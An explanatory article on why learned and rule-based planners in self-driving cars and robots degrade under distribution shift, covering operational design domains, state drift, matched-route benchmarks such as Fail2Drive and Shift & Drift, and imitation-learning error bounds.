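# Why planners in autonomous systems fail outside their design conditions, and how to detect it

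## Autonomous systems, their parts and their design conditions

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and moves, without a person steering it from moment to moment. Self-driving cars, delivery drones and household robot arms are examples. Engineers build these machines from modules, components that each have a defined input and output. The planner is the module that chooses the path and speed the machine will follow over the next few seconds. Planners often perform well in the conditions their makers designed them for, and much worse when those conditions change.

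### The chain of modules

In the classical design the modules form a line, and each passes its result to the next. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) lists perception, prediction, planning and control. Paden, Čáp and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey of Motion Planning and Control Techniques for Self-driving Urban Vehicles*, split the planning stage further, into route planning, a behavioural layer that makes the driving decisions, and motion planning. The full chain then looks like this:

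| Module | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Camera images, laser and radar readings, positioning data | Objects with their type, position and speed; the drivable area; the car's own position |
| Prediction | Positions and speeds of nearby road users | Their likely paths over the next several seconds |
| Route planning | A destination and a map of the road network | A sequence of road segments |
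| Decision-making | The route, nearby road users, signs and signals | A manoeuvre, such as "keep lane" or "stop at the line" |
| Motion planning | The manoeuvre, the car's position, the free space | A trajectory: a path with a speed at each point |
| Control | The trajectory and the car's measured motion | Steering, throttle and brake commands |

The word "planner" usually covers both decision-making and motion planning. *Self-Driving Cars* (2019), a survey, puts the decision horizon at about five seconds. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 70 metres in that time. The decision-making module picks a pose (a position and heading) for the car to reach at that horizon, and a speed for it to have on arrival. The motion planner then works out how to get there within the car's physical limits while keeping passengers comfortable. The controller corrects differences between the planned and actual motion,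 which come partly from inaccuracies in the vehicle model.

Drones can have much the same chain, ending in propellers instead of wheels. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses a delivery drone with such a chain as a running example. Its other example is a robot arm for household chores, in which a single neural network, rather than a chain, turns sensor data into movements.

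### How engineers build a module

Some modules are hand-written. Hand-written decision-making modules are often finite state machines, in which each driving behaviour is a state and rules about the surroundings determine when the car switches states. At a stop line, the rules make the car halt, monitor the other vehicles at the junction, and proceed when its turn comes. According to Paden and colleagues, most teams in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 contest for driverless cars in a simulated urban setting, controlled behaviour this way.

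Exact solutions to the motion-planning problem usually take too much computing, so programmers approximate. They search a graph of possible vehicle states for the shortest way through, or grow a tree of reachable states and keep the best branch, or let a numerical optimiser adjust a trajectory until its cost stops falling. A simple cost might be

J(τ) = w₁ · (distance from lane centre) + w₂ · (harshness of braking and steering) + w₃ · (closeness to obstacles)

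where τ is a candidate trajectory. The planner returns the τ with the lowest J. An engineer picks the terms and sets the weights w₁ to w₃, usually by trying values until the car drives well.

Learned modules get their behaviour from training, which adjusts the internal numbers of a neural network until its outputs match a set of examples. The dominant method for driving is imitation learning, which trains a planner to reproduce recorded expert behaviour. This method does not guarantee that the network will use the right evidence. The network may come to depend on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in the training data without being the reason for it. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) warns of planners that rely heavily on the car's own current motion and make too little use of the cameras.

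Hybrid systems combine learned and hand-written parts. A learned detector may supply input to a hand-written planner, or a neural network may generate trajectories while a hand-written check rejects any that would leave the road or hit something.

An end-to-end model learns the whole mapping from sensor data to driving output. In its older, narrower sense, the term meant a model that turned camera images into steering commands. Most current models output a trajectory instead, and many keep recognisable intermediate stages, such as a map-like view of the scene from above. Guan and colleagues still call these models end-to-end because training adjusts all the stages to improve the final driving behaviour. This approach is meant to address a weakness of modular systems, in which engineers tune the perception module for detection scores that may have little to do with good planning. However,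 *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) notes that tracing a failure to one component is considerably easier in a modular system.

### Design conditions

A component's design conditions are the situations for which its makers trained, tuned or wrote it.

Training data set the design conditions of a learned module. If a network learned from daytime recordings of one city, its design conditions are that city by day, whether or not anyone wrote this down. Tuned parameters also set design conditions, but less visibly. An engineer who adjusts cost weights until the car drives smoothly on a set of test roads has fitted the planner to those roads, but the code shows only the weights. Written assumptions are the easiest to find. The simplest practical vehicle model in Paden and colleagues treats the car as two wheels joined by a rigid link, moving in a plane, and assumes the wheels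 don't slip on the ground. A controller that relies on this model needs good grip, so ice is outside its design conditions.

Road vehicle manufacturers declare part of the design conditions as an operational design domain (ODD), the set of operating conditions in which a driving system is designed to function. An ODD includes limits on environment, geography, time of day and road type. BSI's glossary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes this definition from SAE J3016, the standard that grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. The entry on *operational design domain* in another standards vocabulary gives the example of a system for slow traffic on access-controlled freeways, in fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, a summary of the international specification for writing ODDs, states that only a level 5 vehicle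 has an unlimited domain.

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's commentary on the draft from that March, describes the draft's emphasis on defining the operational design domain (ODD). A defined domain is of little use if the vehicle cannot detect when it has left that domain. Under guidance from the University of York, the vehicle should therefore detect when the conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, if necessary by handing control back to a human driver.

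An operational design domain (ODD) describes, in coarse terms, the conditions in which the whole vehicle is designed to operate. It may permit driving on rainy nights even though the recordings used to train the pedestrian detector include hardly any such nights. On a rainy night, the car is within its ODD, but the detector is outside its design conditions.

### Distribution shift and its kinds

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a component's makers used to build it and those in which it operates. For a learned module, let p_train(x) describe how probable each input x is in the training data, and p_test(x) how probable it is in use. In the simplest case of distribution shift, p_train(x) ≠ p_test(x). Paudel (2022) points out in *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift* that learning methods assume the two distributions are the same, and that in many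 applications they are not.

Suppose a detector fails on 1% of ordinary scenes and 40% of scenes with roadworks. Roadworks make up 0.1% of the training scenes, so its overall failure rate there is 0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 40%, or about 1.04%. In a district where roadworks make up 5% of scenes, the rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 2.95%. The same detector fails nearly three times as often because the mix of scenes has changed.

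Statisticians call this covariate shift. The input distribution p(x) changes, while p(y | x), the right answer for a given input, stays the same. Sinha and colleagues distinguish it from label shift, where p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not, as when a pedestrian detector is moved to a country with more pedestrians. In concept shift, the underlying process changes. Their example is a drone whose motors slowly wear out until a learned model of its flight becomes dangerously inaccurate.

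Shifts also differ in what they change. Some, such as darkness, snow or a different camera, change how the scene looks. Others change the road layout, as when a planner trained on straight highways encounters a roundabout. Paudel similarly distinguishes visual from structural differences.

The behaviour of other people can also shift, which is harder to notice. Drivers in one city may leave a gap for a merging car, while drivers in another close it. The prediction module then receives familiar positions and speeds but predicts the wrong futures, because p(y | x) has changed, which checks on x alone can't detect.

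State drift is distribution shift that the system causes itself, when its small errors carry it into states absent from its training data. For example, a planner trained by imitation may let the car wander half a metre towards the kerb. Expert drivers are rarely there, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back, and the next error is likely to be larger. Guan and colleagues describe such errors compounding until the car leaves its route or collides. State drift can also affect modular systems. Sinha and colleagues describe a hypothetical drone that flies slowly and cautiously while it gathers data on how others react to it. If the drone later flies aggressively, a model learned from those data no longer fits how others react.

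An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a component when it is improbable under the data used to develop that component. The same input can be OOD for one module and ordinary for the next. For example, a purple bus may be new to the detector, but if the planner receives only a bus-sized box and its speed, the planner's input is not unusual. Even when the test and training distributions are the same (p_test = p_train), a model can fail on rare inputs that its finite training set covered thinly. Sinha and colleagues therefore add a second concept, functional uncertainty, which concerns when and where a particular model's individual predictions can be trusted.

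### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the tester replays a recorded drive and measures how far the planner's trajectory at each moment lies from the one the human driver took. The plan has no effect on the recording. In a closed-loop test, usually in a simulator, the car carries out the plan, so the planner's next input depends on where the car went.

State drift can appear only in closed-loop tests, because an open-loop test returns the planner to the expert's position at every step. Guan and colleagues stress that open-loop scores also penalise a safe alternative merely because the recorded driver did something else. Closed-loop scores have weaknesses too, including their dependence on the simulator's realism and the choice of controller. Non-reactive simulation falls between the two. It scores a plan for safety and progress against real recordings, but the other road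 users cannot respond to the plan.

With either kind of test, we are interested in the generalisation gap, which is how much a planner's score falls between familiar situations and matched or comparable unfamiliar ones.

### A lane closed by cones

In an invented example, a car is travelling at 50 km/h behind a van in the right-hand lane of a road with two lanes in their direction. Sixty metres ahead of the car, a slanting row of cones closes the lane and leads traffic left across a solid white line.

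Perception receives the images and laser readings and should return a row of small fixed obstacles and a narrower drivable area. Its training data contained few cones, so it labels them "unknown object". If it reports them when they are 60 metres away, the car can stop with gentle braking of about 1.6 m/s². If it reports them only at 25 metres, the car needs about 3.9 m/s², which passengers feel as hard braking.

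The prediction module was trained on data from open roads, where vehicles mostly keep their lane. It predicts that the van will continue straight through the cones. The van instead moves left, into the space the planner was treating as free.

The decision-making module has a rule against changing lanes over a solid line, so it returns "stop". A planner without the rule could also stop. Suppose its cost function adds 100 units for crossing a solid line and 1 unit for each second of waiting. Over a five-second horizon, waiting adds at most 5 units, so the planner chooses to wait every time it replans. Those weights suited roads where solid lines always applied. The control module receives a trajectory that ends in a stop and follows it accurately on dry tarmac.

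The detector gave the unfamiliar cones an odd label, but this did no harm as long as it reported their positions in time. The planner mishandled the white line even though the line was thoroughly familiar.

An end-to-end model receives the images and returns a trajectory. If its training recordings mostly show drivers following the vehicle in front, it may get round the cones safely by following the van. It would then be relying on a shortcut, and might fail at the same cones when there is no van to follow.

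### From the model to the whole system

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) framed the problem mainly around the model in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda on accidents in machine learning. The model is trained on one distribution, p₀, and deployed on another, p*. It should often perform well on p*, and it should detect when it is performing badly. Their example is a cleaning robot that uses harsh factory-floor materials in an office. They worried most about silent failure, in which a model is wrong but reports high confidence.

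They also explain why reweighting the training data, the obvious statistical remedy, is weak. This method estimates performance on p* by weighting each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x), so every roadworks scene in the detector calculation above would count fifty times. An estimate that depends on a few heavily weighted scenes is unreliable. The method also assumes that p(y | x) has not changed, which nobody can verify without correct answers from the new setting.

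Sinha and colleagues shifted the question to whether the system as a whole still works. Their drone would probably fly on as before if its detector missed a distant bird of an unknown breed, but it might crash if the detector missed a nearby tree. Missing the tree is a task-relevant failure, a component error that would change the safety or success of the plan. A model's average accuracy does not distinguish between these two errors or show whether errors occur singly or in runs. A shift such as nightfall produces runs of errors because it lasts for the whole trip.

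This view changes what a runtime monitor should detect. A runtime monitor is a separate check that runs alongside the system and raises an alarm when a component's output should not be trusted. An alarm about the bird would be a false alarm, because the system would have coped, while failing to raise one about the tree would be a miss. After an alarm, the system needs a fallback, which is a simpler or more cautious behaviour to switch to. The fallback can also be dangerous. For example, a drone with limited sensing should not land on a busy road.

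The paper contains no experiments, and its drone and robot arm are conceptual examples. It argues that errors matter through their consequences. This is hard to dispute but harder to act on, because someone has to work out how each error affects every module downstream. Sinha and colleagues say that certified combinations of monitor and fallback are broadly understudied for systems as complex as their drone.

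## Measuring what a planner loses outside its design conditions

If a car completes only 55% of a set of unusual routes, the planner may be poor on every road, the routes may be hard for any driver, or the unusual element may have caused the failures. A single score cannot separate these explanations, so a tester measures a generalisation gap by running the same planner on the same road twice and changing only one thing between the runs.

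### One change at a time

Suppose the tester wants to know whether a planner copes with hay bales in its lane. In the first run a parked car blocks part of the lane, as in the training data. In the second, hay bales stand in the same spot, and the road, the starting position and the traffic stay as they were. Both runs have to be closed-loop, because the trouble may start only after the car has begun to swerve. The tester repeats each run several times, since simulators vary from run to run, and then computes

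gap = 100 × (M_new − M_familiar) / M_familiar

where M is any score for which higher is better. A gap of −20% means that the planner lost a fifth of its familiar score. The two scores belong in the report next to the gap. A planner that falls from 10 to 9 has a smaller gap than one that falls from 90 to 72, but nobody would prefer it.

### Fail2Drive and its matched routes

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) uses this method in CARLA, a driving simulator common in closed-loop research. The benchmark has 100 pairs of routes, which average 219 metres in length. One route in each pair uses standard CARLA content. The other has the same location and traffic but adds a scenario from one of 17 new classes. Developers may not train on the new scenarios, though they may pretrain on other data.

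The classes fall into four groups. In the robustness group, the new element is harmless, such as roadworks in the opposite lane, and the car should drive on. In the lateral group, the car must steer round something unfamiliar. In the longitudinal group, it must slow or stop for something unfamiliar, such as an animal where CARLA would normally put a pedestrian. In the behavioural group, it must do something that standard CARLA data rarely contain, such as wait at a completely blocked road.

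Gerstenecker and colleagues ran seven learned planners and one rule-based expert, three times each. Each planner gets a driving score (DS), the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for infractions, and a success rate (SR), the share of routes completed without a serious fault. The harmonic mean, 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR), combines the two and stays close to the lower one.

| Planner | Main input | Success rate (%), familiar → shifted | Change | Harmonic mean, familiar → shifted | Change |
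|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1 → 31.4 | −19.7% | 30.3 → 27.5 | −9.1% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3 → 27.6 | −24.0% | 41.2 → 33.9 | −17.6% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0 → 46.0 | −11.5% | 52.5 → 48.5 | −7.7% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7 → 56.7 | −19.8% | 72.4 → 61.5 | −15.1% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3 → 55.0 | −30.6% | 80.9 → 62.2 | −23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5 → 61.1 | −22.2% | 80.8 → 67.5 | −16.5% |
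| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0 → 58.0 | −31.8% | 86.4 → 64.8 | −25.0% |
| Rule-based expert | True simulator data | 97.0 → 95.3 | −1.8% | 96.3 → 94.6 | −1.7% |

SimLingo, which builds on a vision-language model, had a driving score of 82.6 and a success rate of 79.3% on the familiar routes. The harmonic mean of the two is 2 × 82.6 × 79.3 / (82.6 + 79.3), or 80.9. On the shifted routes, the driving score was 71.7 and the success rate 55.0%, which gives a harmonic mean of 62.2. The gap is therefore 100 × (62.2 − 80.9) / 80.9, or −23.1%. The driving score, which gives credit for part of a route, fell by only 13.2%, so most of the loss comes from routes that SimLingo no longer completed properly.

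The paper's headline result is an average drop in success rate of 22.8%, which is the mean of the seven relative changes for the learned planners. Their average drop in percentage points is 15.0, so reading 22.8% as percentage points overstates the loss by about half.

Relative changes can also be misleading when the familiar score is low. On the lateral scenarios, UniAD's harmonic mean rose by 84.2%, from about 7 on the familiar versions to 13.0, which is not evidence of good generalisation. Orion's small gap has a similar weakness, since Orion already failed about half of the familiar routes.

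Chance variation matters less for large gaps than for small ones. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists SimLingo's success rate on an older set of CARLA routes as 67.3%, plus or minus 2.1 points. A drop of 24 points is far outside that range. HiP-AD's gap of 15.1% and TransFuser++'s gap of 16.5% are too close to rank the two planners.

### Blocked roads and printed walls

Gerstenecker and colleagues looked more closely at the failures of the four planners that scored above 70 on familiar routes: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. On average, their harmonic means fell by 53.6% in the behavioural group, 33.6% in the lateral group, 7.2% in the longitudinal group and about 4% in the robustness group.

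In one behavioural scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales block the entire road, and the car should stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator clears them. PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5% of its harmonic mean here, although the simulator gave it the true position of every object. TransFuser++ lost the least, 26.7%. In one of its failures, it correctly detected a vehicle ahead but still planned to drive at full speed, so testing the detector alone would not have revealed the problem.

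A harder version puts a large wall across the road. In four cases out of five, the wall carries a full-size photograph of a road. All four planners' harmonic means fell from around 100 to 0. SimLingo tried to go round one wall by changing lanes. At another, it followed the road in the photograph and correctly identified a car in the picture. TransFuser++ also failed, although it has lidar, which measures distances with laser light and cannot register a flat surface as open road.

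The lateral group's results suggest that the planners use shortcuts. When the testers removed the main warning sign from a roadworks scene, TransFuser++ fell from 33.15 to 0. PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to 0 when they removed the cones and left the sign. In both cases the obstacle was still in the lane. The planners had apparently relied on one familiar cue to decide when to change lanes.

The falls in the table are not all comparable, because some pairs match more closely than others. A roadworks scene with missing cones is paired with an ordinary roadworks scene, which isolates the effect of the missing cones. A scene with a blocked road or a wall is paired with the same road with nothing on it, so the gap combines the effect of unfamiliarity with any added difficulty of stopping and waiting rather than driving on. To separate the two, a tester would need a third run with a kind of full blockage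 that the planner had encountered in training. The 17 classes also share only 100 pairs, about six each, so the result for any single class comes from just a few roads.

Scoring rules can also create part of a gap. When stickers or snow partly covered the stop signs, SimLingo's stop infractions rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios. SimLingo still recognised the signs but stopped further back from the line than usual, which CARLA counts as an infraction.

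### Why the expert lost so little

The rule-based expert at the bottom of the table lost only 1.7% of its harmonic mean. This is very weak evidence that rules generalise, because Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended an existing expert, PDMLite, to handle their new scenarios and confirm that each one was solvable. The shifted routes were therefore within the expert's design conditions, although they were outside those of the learned planners.

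*Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) later tested this same expert outside the scenarios it was designed for, using a vending machine that stuck out into the lane by varying amounts. Measurements of the scene confirmed that the car could always get past, but the expert hit the machine in every run.

The main purpose of the tests was to replace the single matched pair with a sweep. In one set of scenarios, two parked cars narrow the road in twelve steps, from a gap of 3.64 metres to none. The test car's body is 1.84 metres wide, and the testers classed any gap under 2.30 metres as blocked, to leave room for mirrors and a margin. At each width, they estimated how often the planner tried to get through and how often it did so without contact. Unlike a matched pair, the sweep locates the width at which the planner's behaviour changes. One planner, TFv6, stopped trying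 once the gap became too narrow, while another, BridgeDrive, drove on at every width.

The sweep also exposed a defect in the driving score, which can be higher for a planner that crashes than for one that stops. At the four blocked widths, SimLingo hit the parked cars in all twelve runs and averaged 52.2. TransFuser++ and the expert stopped every time and averaged 40.6 and 37.8, respectively. SimLingo gained more points for distance covered than it lost for the collision. The defect matters less on Fail2Drive's own blocked roads, where a car that waits can still finish once the road clears.

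Bulat and colleagues therefore propose a different summary, which they call decision accuracy:

decision accuracy = ½ × (share of clean passes where the way is passable + share of stops where it is blocked)

A planner that always stops scores 0.5, and one that always drives on scores at most 0.5. The expert scored 0.74 on the driving scenarios that included a reason to stop. The best learned planner, TFv6, scored 0.60, not far above a planner that always stops. Learned planners that stopped reliably at a closed gap still rarely waited for a break in oncoming traffic before turning left.

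The same measure works for other machines. Bulat and colleagues tested a simulated warehouse robot in three kinds of narrowing aisle, and its learned navigation policy stopped at blocked gaps in only one kind. Two versions with additional training passed more gaps cleanly but no longer stopped at all. Counting only successful passages would have made the additional training look like an improvement.

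### Newer planners on the same routes

*Fail2Drive* tested planners that were current when it appeared. *AutoAgent0* (2026) lists success rates for five others, from which the last column follows.

| Planner | Familiar (%) | Shifted (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignDrive | 75.7 | 62.7 | −17% |
| BevAD | 83.3 | 68.7 | −18% |
| TFv6 | 93.3 | 70.7 | −24% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 74.0 | 52.7 | −29% |
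| BridgeDrive | 95.0 | 75.0 | −21% |

BridgeDrive now completes 75% of the shifted routes, compared with 61.1% for the best of the original seven. Scores have risen on both kinds of route, but the average relative drop among these five planners is about 22%, almost the same as before.

*AutoAgent0* adds a layer of checks and recovery manoeuvres around an existing planner without changing it. With this layer, SparseDriveV2 completed 85.7% of familiar routes and 81.0% of shifted ones, so the gap between the two fell from 29% to about 5%. The system also had lidar and separately trained detectors for pedestrians and static obstacles, so the improvement comes from the whole system and is partly due to better perception.

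### Five cities at once

*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of real traffic instead of invented scenes like Fail2Drive's, but it has no matched pairs. It tests five planners from nuPlan, a dataset and simulator based on drives in North America and Singapore. The planners ran without retraining in 1,182 scenarios: 490 in Sindelfingen, 206 in Stuttgart, 205 in Munich, 101 in Berlin and 180 in San Francisco. The simulator supplies the positions and speeds of all road users, so the test does not cover perception.

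A drone filmed the traffic from above, which avoids a problem with recordings made from a car. Those recordings omit anyone hidden from the car's sensors, so a planner that takes a different path from the recorded driver may drive through a spot where a pedestrian stood without the test registering a collision. The testers cut 18-second episodes from the drone recordings and picked one vehicle in each for the planner to control. They discarded episodes in which that vehicle collided, left the road or barely moved when the original driving was replayed.

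Scores run from 0 to 100. An episode with a serious safety violation scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted average of progress, comfort, time to collision and similar measures. The results below come from non-reactive simulation.

| Planner | Method | nuPlan | Five cities | Change | No at-fault collision (%) | Progress along route (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.8 | 48.1 | −48% | 89.3 | 50.2 |
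| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 34.0 | −60% | 86.0 | 36.2 |
| PLUTO | Imitation, then rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | −60% | 89.0 | 39.1 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 37.5 | −58% | 78.9 | 48.7 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 72.6 | −23% | 89.3 | 83.3 |
| Recorded human | | 96.4 | 90.7 | −6% | 100.0 | 99.1 |

The last two columns refer to the five cities. Reinforcement learning trains a planner by letting it drive in simulation and rewarding good results. The five planners' scores are within ten points of one another on nuPlan but nearly 39 points apart in the new cities, a gap that would have been hard to predict from the nuPlan results.

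Much of CaRL's lead over PDM-Closed and PLUTO in the table comes from driving on in an unfamiliar city where they stood still or crept. CaRL covered 83% of the distance that the human drivers covered, and PLUTO covered 39%. CaRL and PDM-Closed avoided at-fault collisions equally often, and PLUTO was only 0.3 points behind. In reactive simulation, where nearby vehicles respond to the car, CaRL had at-fault collisions in 15.6% of scenarios, against 9.9% for PDM-Closed and 10.7% for PLUTO. A buyer who cared only about collisions would pick PDM-Closed. The Diffusion Planner had the most collisions and also made poor progress.

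CaRL also had an advantage in its training reward, which covers progress, safety and comfort and, as Canevaro and colleagues acknowledge, aligns directly with the nuPlan metrics. The imitation planners had learned to resemble human drivers, which the metrics measure only indirectly. This alignment cannot fully explain CaRL's result, because PDM-Closed is designed for much the same goals and lost nearly half its score. Canevaro and colleagues leave open how much of the result comes from the reward, closed-loop training or the flexibility of a learned policy.

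The testers also scored the new cities more leniently than nuPlan. They let a car stray up to 3 metres outside the drivable area, compared with 0.3 metres originally. They cut the minimum time to collision from 1.0 to 0.5 seconds and relaxed the limits on braking, acceleration and driving direction. They made these changes because the recorded human drivers scored only about 65 under the original limits, mostly because those limits penalised safe manoeuvres in crowded streets. The same drivers scored about 90 under the new limits. The changes are sensible, but they mean that the two score columns are not directly comparable. The original limits would probably have made every drop in score larger.

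The drivable-area check hardly distinguishes the planners with a 3-metre tolerance, because all of them passed it in at least 97.6% of scenarios. *G2DP* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study by some of the same researchers, used 411 scenarios from the same drone recordings, and the planners passed in only 49% to 70% of them. The two studies filtered their scenarios differently, so the tolerance may not explain the whole difference.

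The mix of cities also affects the ranking. Sindelfingen supplies 41% of the scenarios, and PLUTO scored only 11.9 there. The Diffusion Planner is slightly ahead when all scenarios are pooled, but PLUTO leads by 46.9 to 33.1 when each city counts equally. PLUTO's overall score also rises from 36.7 to 63.0 when the surrounding vehicles react to it. A planner's measured loss in new cities therefore depends heavily on which cities the tester chose and how the simulated surrounding vehicles behave.

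It is also unknown which feature of the new cities caused the losses, because road layouts, the number of pedestrians and cyclists, and local driving habits all changed together. Canevaro and colleagues list separating these causes as future work.

Yu and colleagues report a later planner, G2DP, that steers a diffusion planner's output away from places other road users will probably occupy. In their 411 scenarios, G2DP avoided at-fault collisions in 81.3% of cases and made 54.4% of the expert's progress, compared with 70.3% and 47.5% for the ordinary Diffusion Planner. These figures are not comparable with those in the table above because the scenarios differ. Yu and colleagues did not test CaRL.

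### Errors in steering and acceleration

The second half of Canevaro and colleagues' benchmark tests for state drift. Here the roads can stay familiar, and the simulator adds random errors to the acceleration and steering rate that the planner commands. Independent noise is a fresh random error at every step, like jitter in the machinery. Correlated noise carries over from one step to the next:

x_{k+1} = x_k − θ x_k Δt + σ √Δt ε_k

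Here x_k is the error at step k, Δt is the length of a step, ε_k is a standard normal random number drawn at each step, σ is the strength of the noise, and θ is the rate at which old errors fade. With θ = 2 per second, an error persists for about half a second, as a push from a crosswind might. The table gives scores at the strongest setting, where σ is 0.3 rad/s for the steering rate and 1.5 m/s² for acceleration.

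| Planner | nuPlan, no noise | Independent | Correlated | Five cities, no noise | Correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 76.5 | 70.5 | 48.1 | 40.9 |
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 52.0 | 42.7 | 34.0 | 23.1 |
| PLUTO | 92.9 | 67.9 | 63.4 | 36.7 | 29.8 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 63.4 | 52.9 | 37.5 | 30.0 |
| CaRL | 93.9 | 88.4 | 87.1 | 72.6 | 68.6 |

Correlated noise did more damage to every planner because successive errors push the car in the same direction instead of cancelling out. This happened even though correlated errors are typically smaller for the same σ, with a long-run standard deviation of σ/√(2θ), which is half of σ. In one run the Diffusion Planner moved away from the lane centre over several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic, while CaRL stayed in the middle of its lane.

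The imitation planners lost the most, even though their training had included some recovery from disturbed positions. This agrees with the theory that their errors accumulate. PDM-Closed, whose rules steer it back towards the lane, lost less than they did but more than CaRL. Some of the smaller differences are uncertain because each score is an average over three random seeds. The Diffusion Planner's results varied by about 7.5 points under each kind of noise, so the 10.5-point difference between the two kinds is uncertain. CaRL's scores under the two kinds are indistinguishable.

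In Canevaro and colleagues' results, noise and new cities together lowered scores by less than the sum of their separate effects, although the paper describes the two as compounding each other non-additively. Correlated noise lowered PlanTF's score by 41.6 points on nuPlan and by 10.9 in the new cities. Every planner also lost a smaller share of its noise-free score to noise in the new cities than on nuPlan. This may be because a car that is hardly moving has little opportunity to drift.

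### An unfamiliar road can be an easier one

Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving*, found no loss of performance when they tested a planner outside its training conditions. The planner uses flow matching, a method that turns a simple starting point into a control sequence in a few steps. They trained it on about 35 hours of driving, at an average of 23 km/h, on simulated streets and roundabouts in Parma. They then tested it on motorway sections, at up to 90 km/h, and on city streets in held-out parts of the map.

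The planner collided in 3.75% of episodes in the familiar scenarios and 2.75% in the unfamiliar ones. It stayed on the drivable surface in 93.75% of familiar episodes and 98% of unfamiliar ones. Ceresini and colleagues conclude that the planner generalises reliably.

The comparison does not support that conclusion, because the two sets differ in difficulty as well as familiarity. The motorways have no sharp turns or junctions, which were the planner's main difficulty in town, and this can hide any loss caused by unfamiliar roads. In the researchers' videos, the car holds the lane centre less precisely at motorway speed, but none of the reported scores measures this. The paper also gives only combined results for the motorways and the held-back streets. The unfamiliar set has 100 episodes, so each collision counts for 1%, and a single pass through them cannot produce a rate of 2.75%.

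The study shows only that, in this simulator, a planner that sees the scene as a simple overhead map can follow a motorway lane at speeds absent from its training data. To isolate the effect of speed, a test would use the same road and raise only the speed.

### What simulation leaves out

The three simulators leave out different things. CARLA produces camera images, but Gerstenecker and colleagues call its realism limited and do not claim that their results transfer to real roads. They consider robustness in CARLA necessary but not sufficient for robustness on the road. The nuPlan and Parma simulators give planners a list or map of objects, so tests in them exclude detection errors, such as missing a pedestrian at dusk. Ceresini and colleagues randomly shifted object positions and speeds during training to imitate such errors, but their simulator does not include sensor noise or hidden road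 users.

Simulated people also behave unrealistically. In non-reactive simulation, a cyclist will ride into a car that has stopped to let them pass. In reactive simulation, the surrounding vehicles follow simple rules. When Canevaro and colleagues replayed recorded human drivers among such vehicles, the humans had at-fault collisions in about 22% of scenarios, although the recordings contained none. Some of the collisions counted against planners in the benchmark must have the same cause. The drift test also uses a standard noise disturbance, which makes planners comparable but is not based on measurements of any vehicle.

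Some simulators now produce more realistic images by using neural networks to reconstruct streets from recordings. Bulat and colleagues consider these simulators a natural next step, but find that they require too much computation for the many repeated runs in a sweep. Nobody has yet worked out how to certify the exact width of a gap in a reconstructed scene, either.

Fail2Drive gives every pair the same weight, whether the shifted route contains a covered stop sign or a photograph of a road on a wall. To estimate a fleet's failure rate from the gaps Fail2Drive measures, an operator would have to weight each scenario by how often it occurs where the cars drive, as in the earlier calculation with roadworks. Those frequencies have to come from records of real driving, because even a perfect simulator would not supply them.

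## Why learned planners fail away from their training data

A generalisation gap measures how much worse a planner performs away from its training data, but it doesn't identify the cause. In planners that learn by imitation, the cause may be small errors that accumulate, reliance on a shortcut, a training objective that rewards the wrong thing, or extrapolation to situations the training data doesn't cover. Several of these can contribute to the same crash, but they leave different signs, and fixing one may not fix another.

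### Small errors that accumulate

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, in which engineers collect pairs of situations and expert actions and train a network on them. The training treats the pairs as independent, although in driving each action affects the next situation. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed how much this can increase the planner's errors.

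Suppose a drive lasts T steps, and each step has a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). In the situations that the expert meets, the learner picks a different action with probability ε per step. Until their first disagreement, the learner and the expert are in the same situation. The chance that they have disagreed by step t is at most tε. After that, the learner may be somewhere the training data never covered, so the bound assumes the worst, a cost of 1 at every remaining step. The learner's expected extra cost at step t is therefore at most tε, which is no more than Tε. Adding up all T steps gives

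J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J(π) is the learner's total expected cost and J(π*) is the expert's. A drive twice as long can cost four times as much extra. For some problems the extra cost really does grow this fast, so no cleverer proof can remove the square without further assumptions.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a better bound for a learner whose ε is small in the situations that the learner itself gets into. The proof uses a series of hybrid drivers. Hybrid πₜ lets the learner drive for the first t steps and the expert for the rest, so π₀ is the expert and π_T is the learner. The total difference between them is the sum of the differences between neighbours:

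J(π) − J(π*) = Σₜ [J(πₜ) − J(πₜ₋₁)], for t = 1 to T

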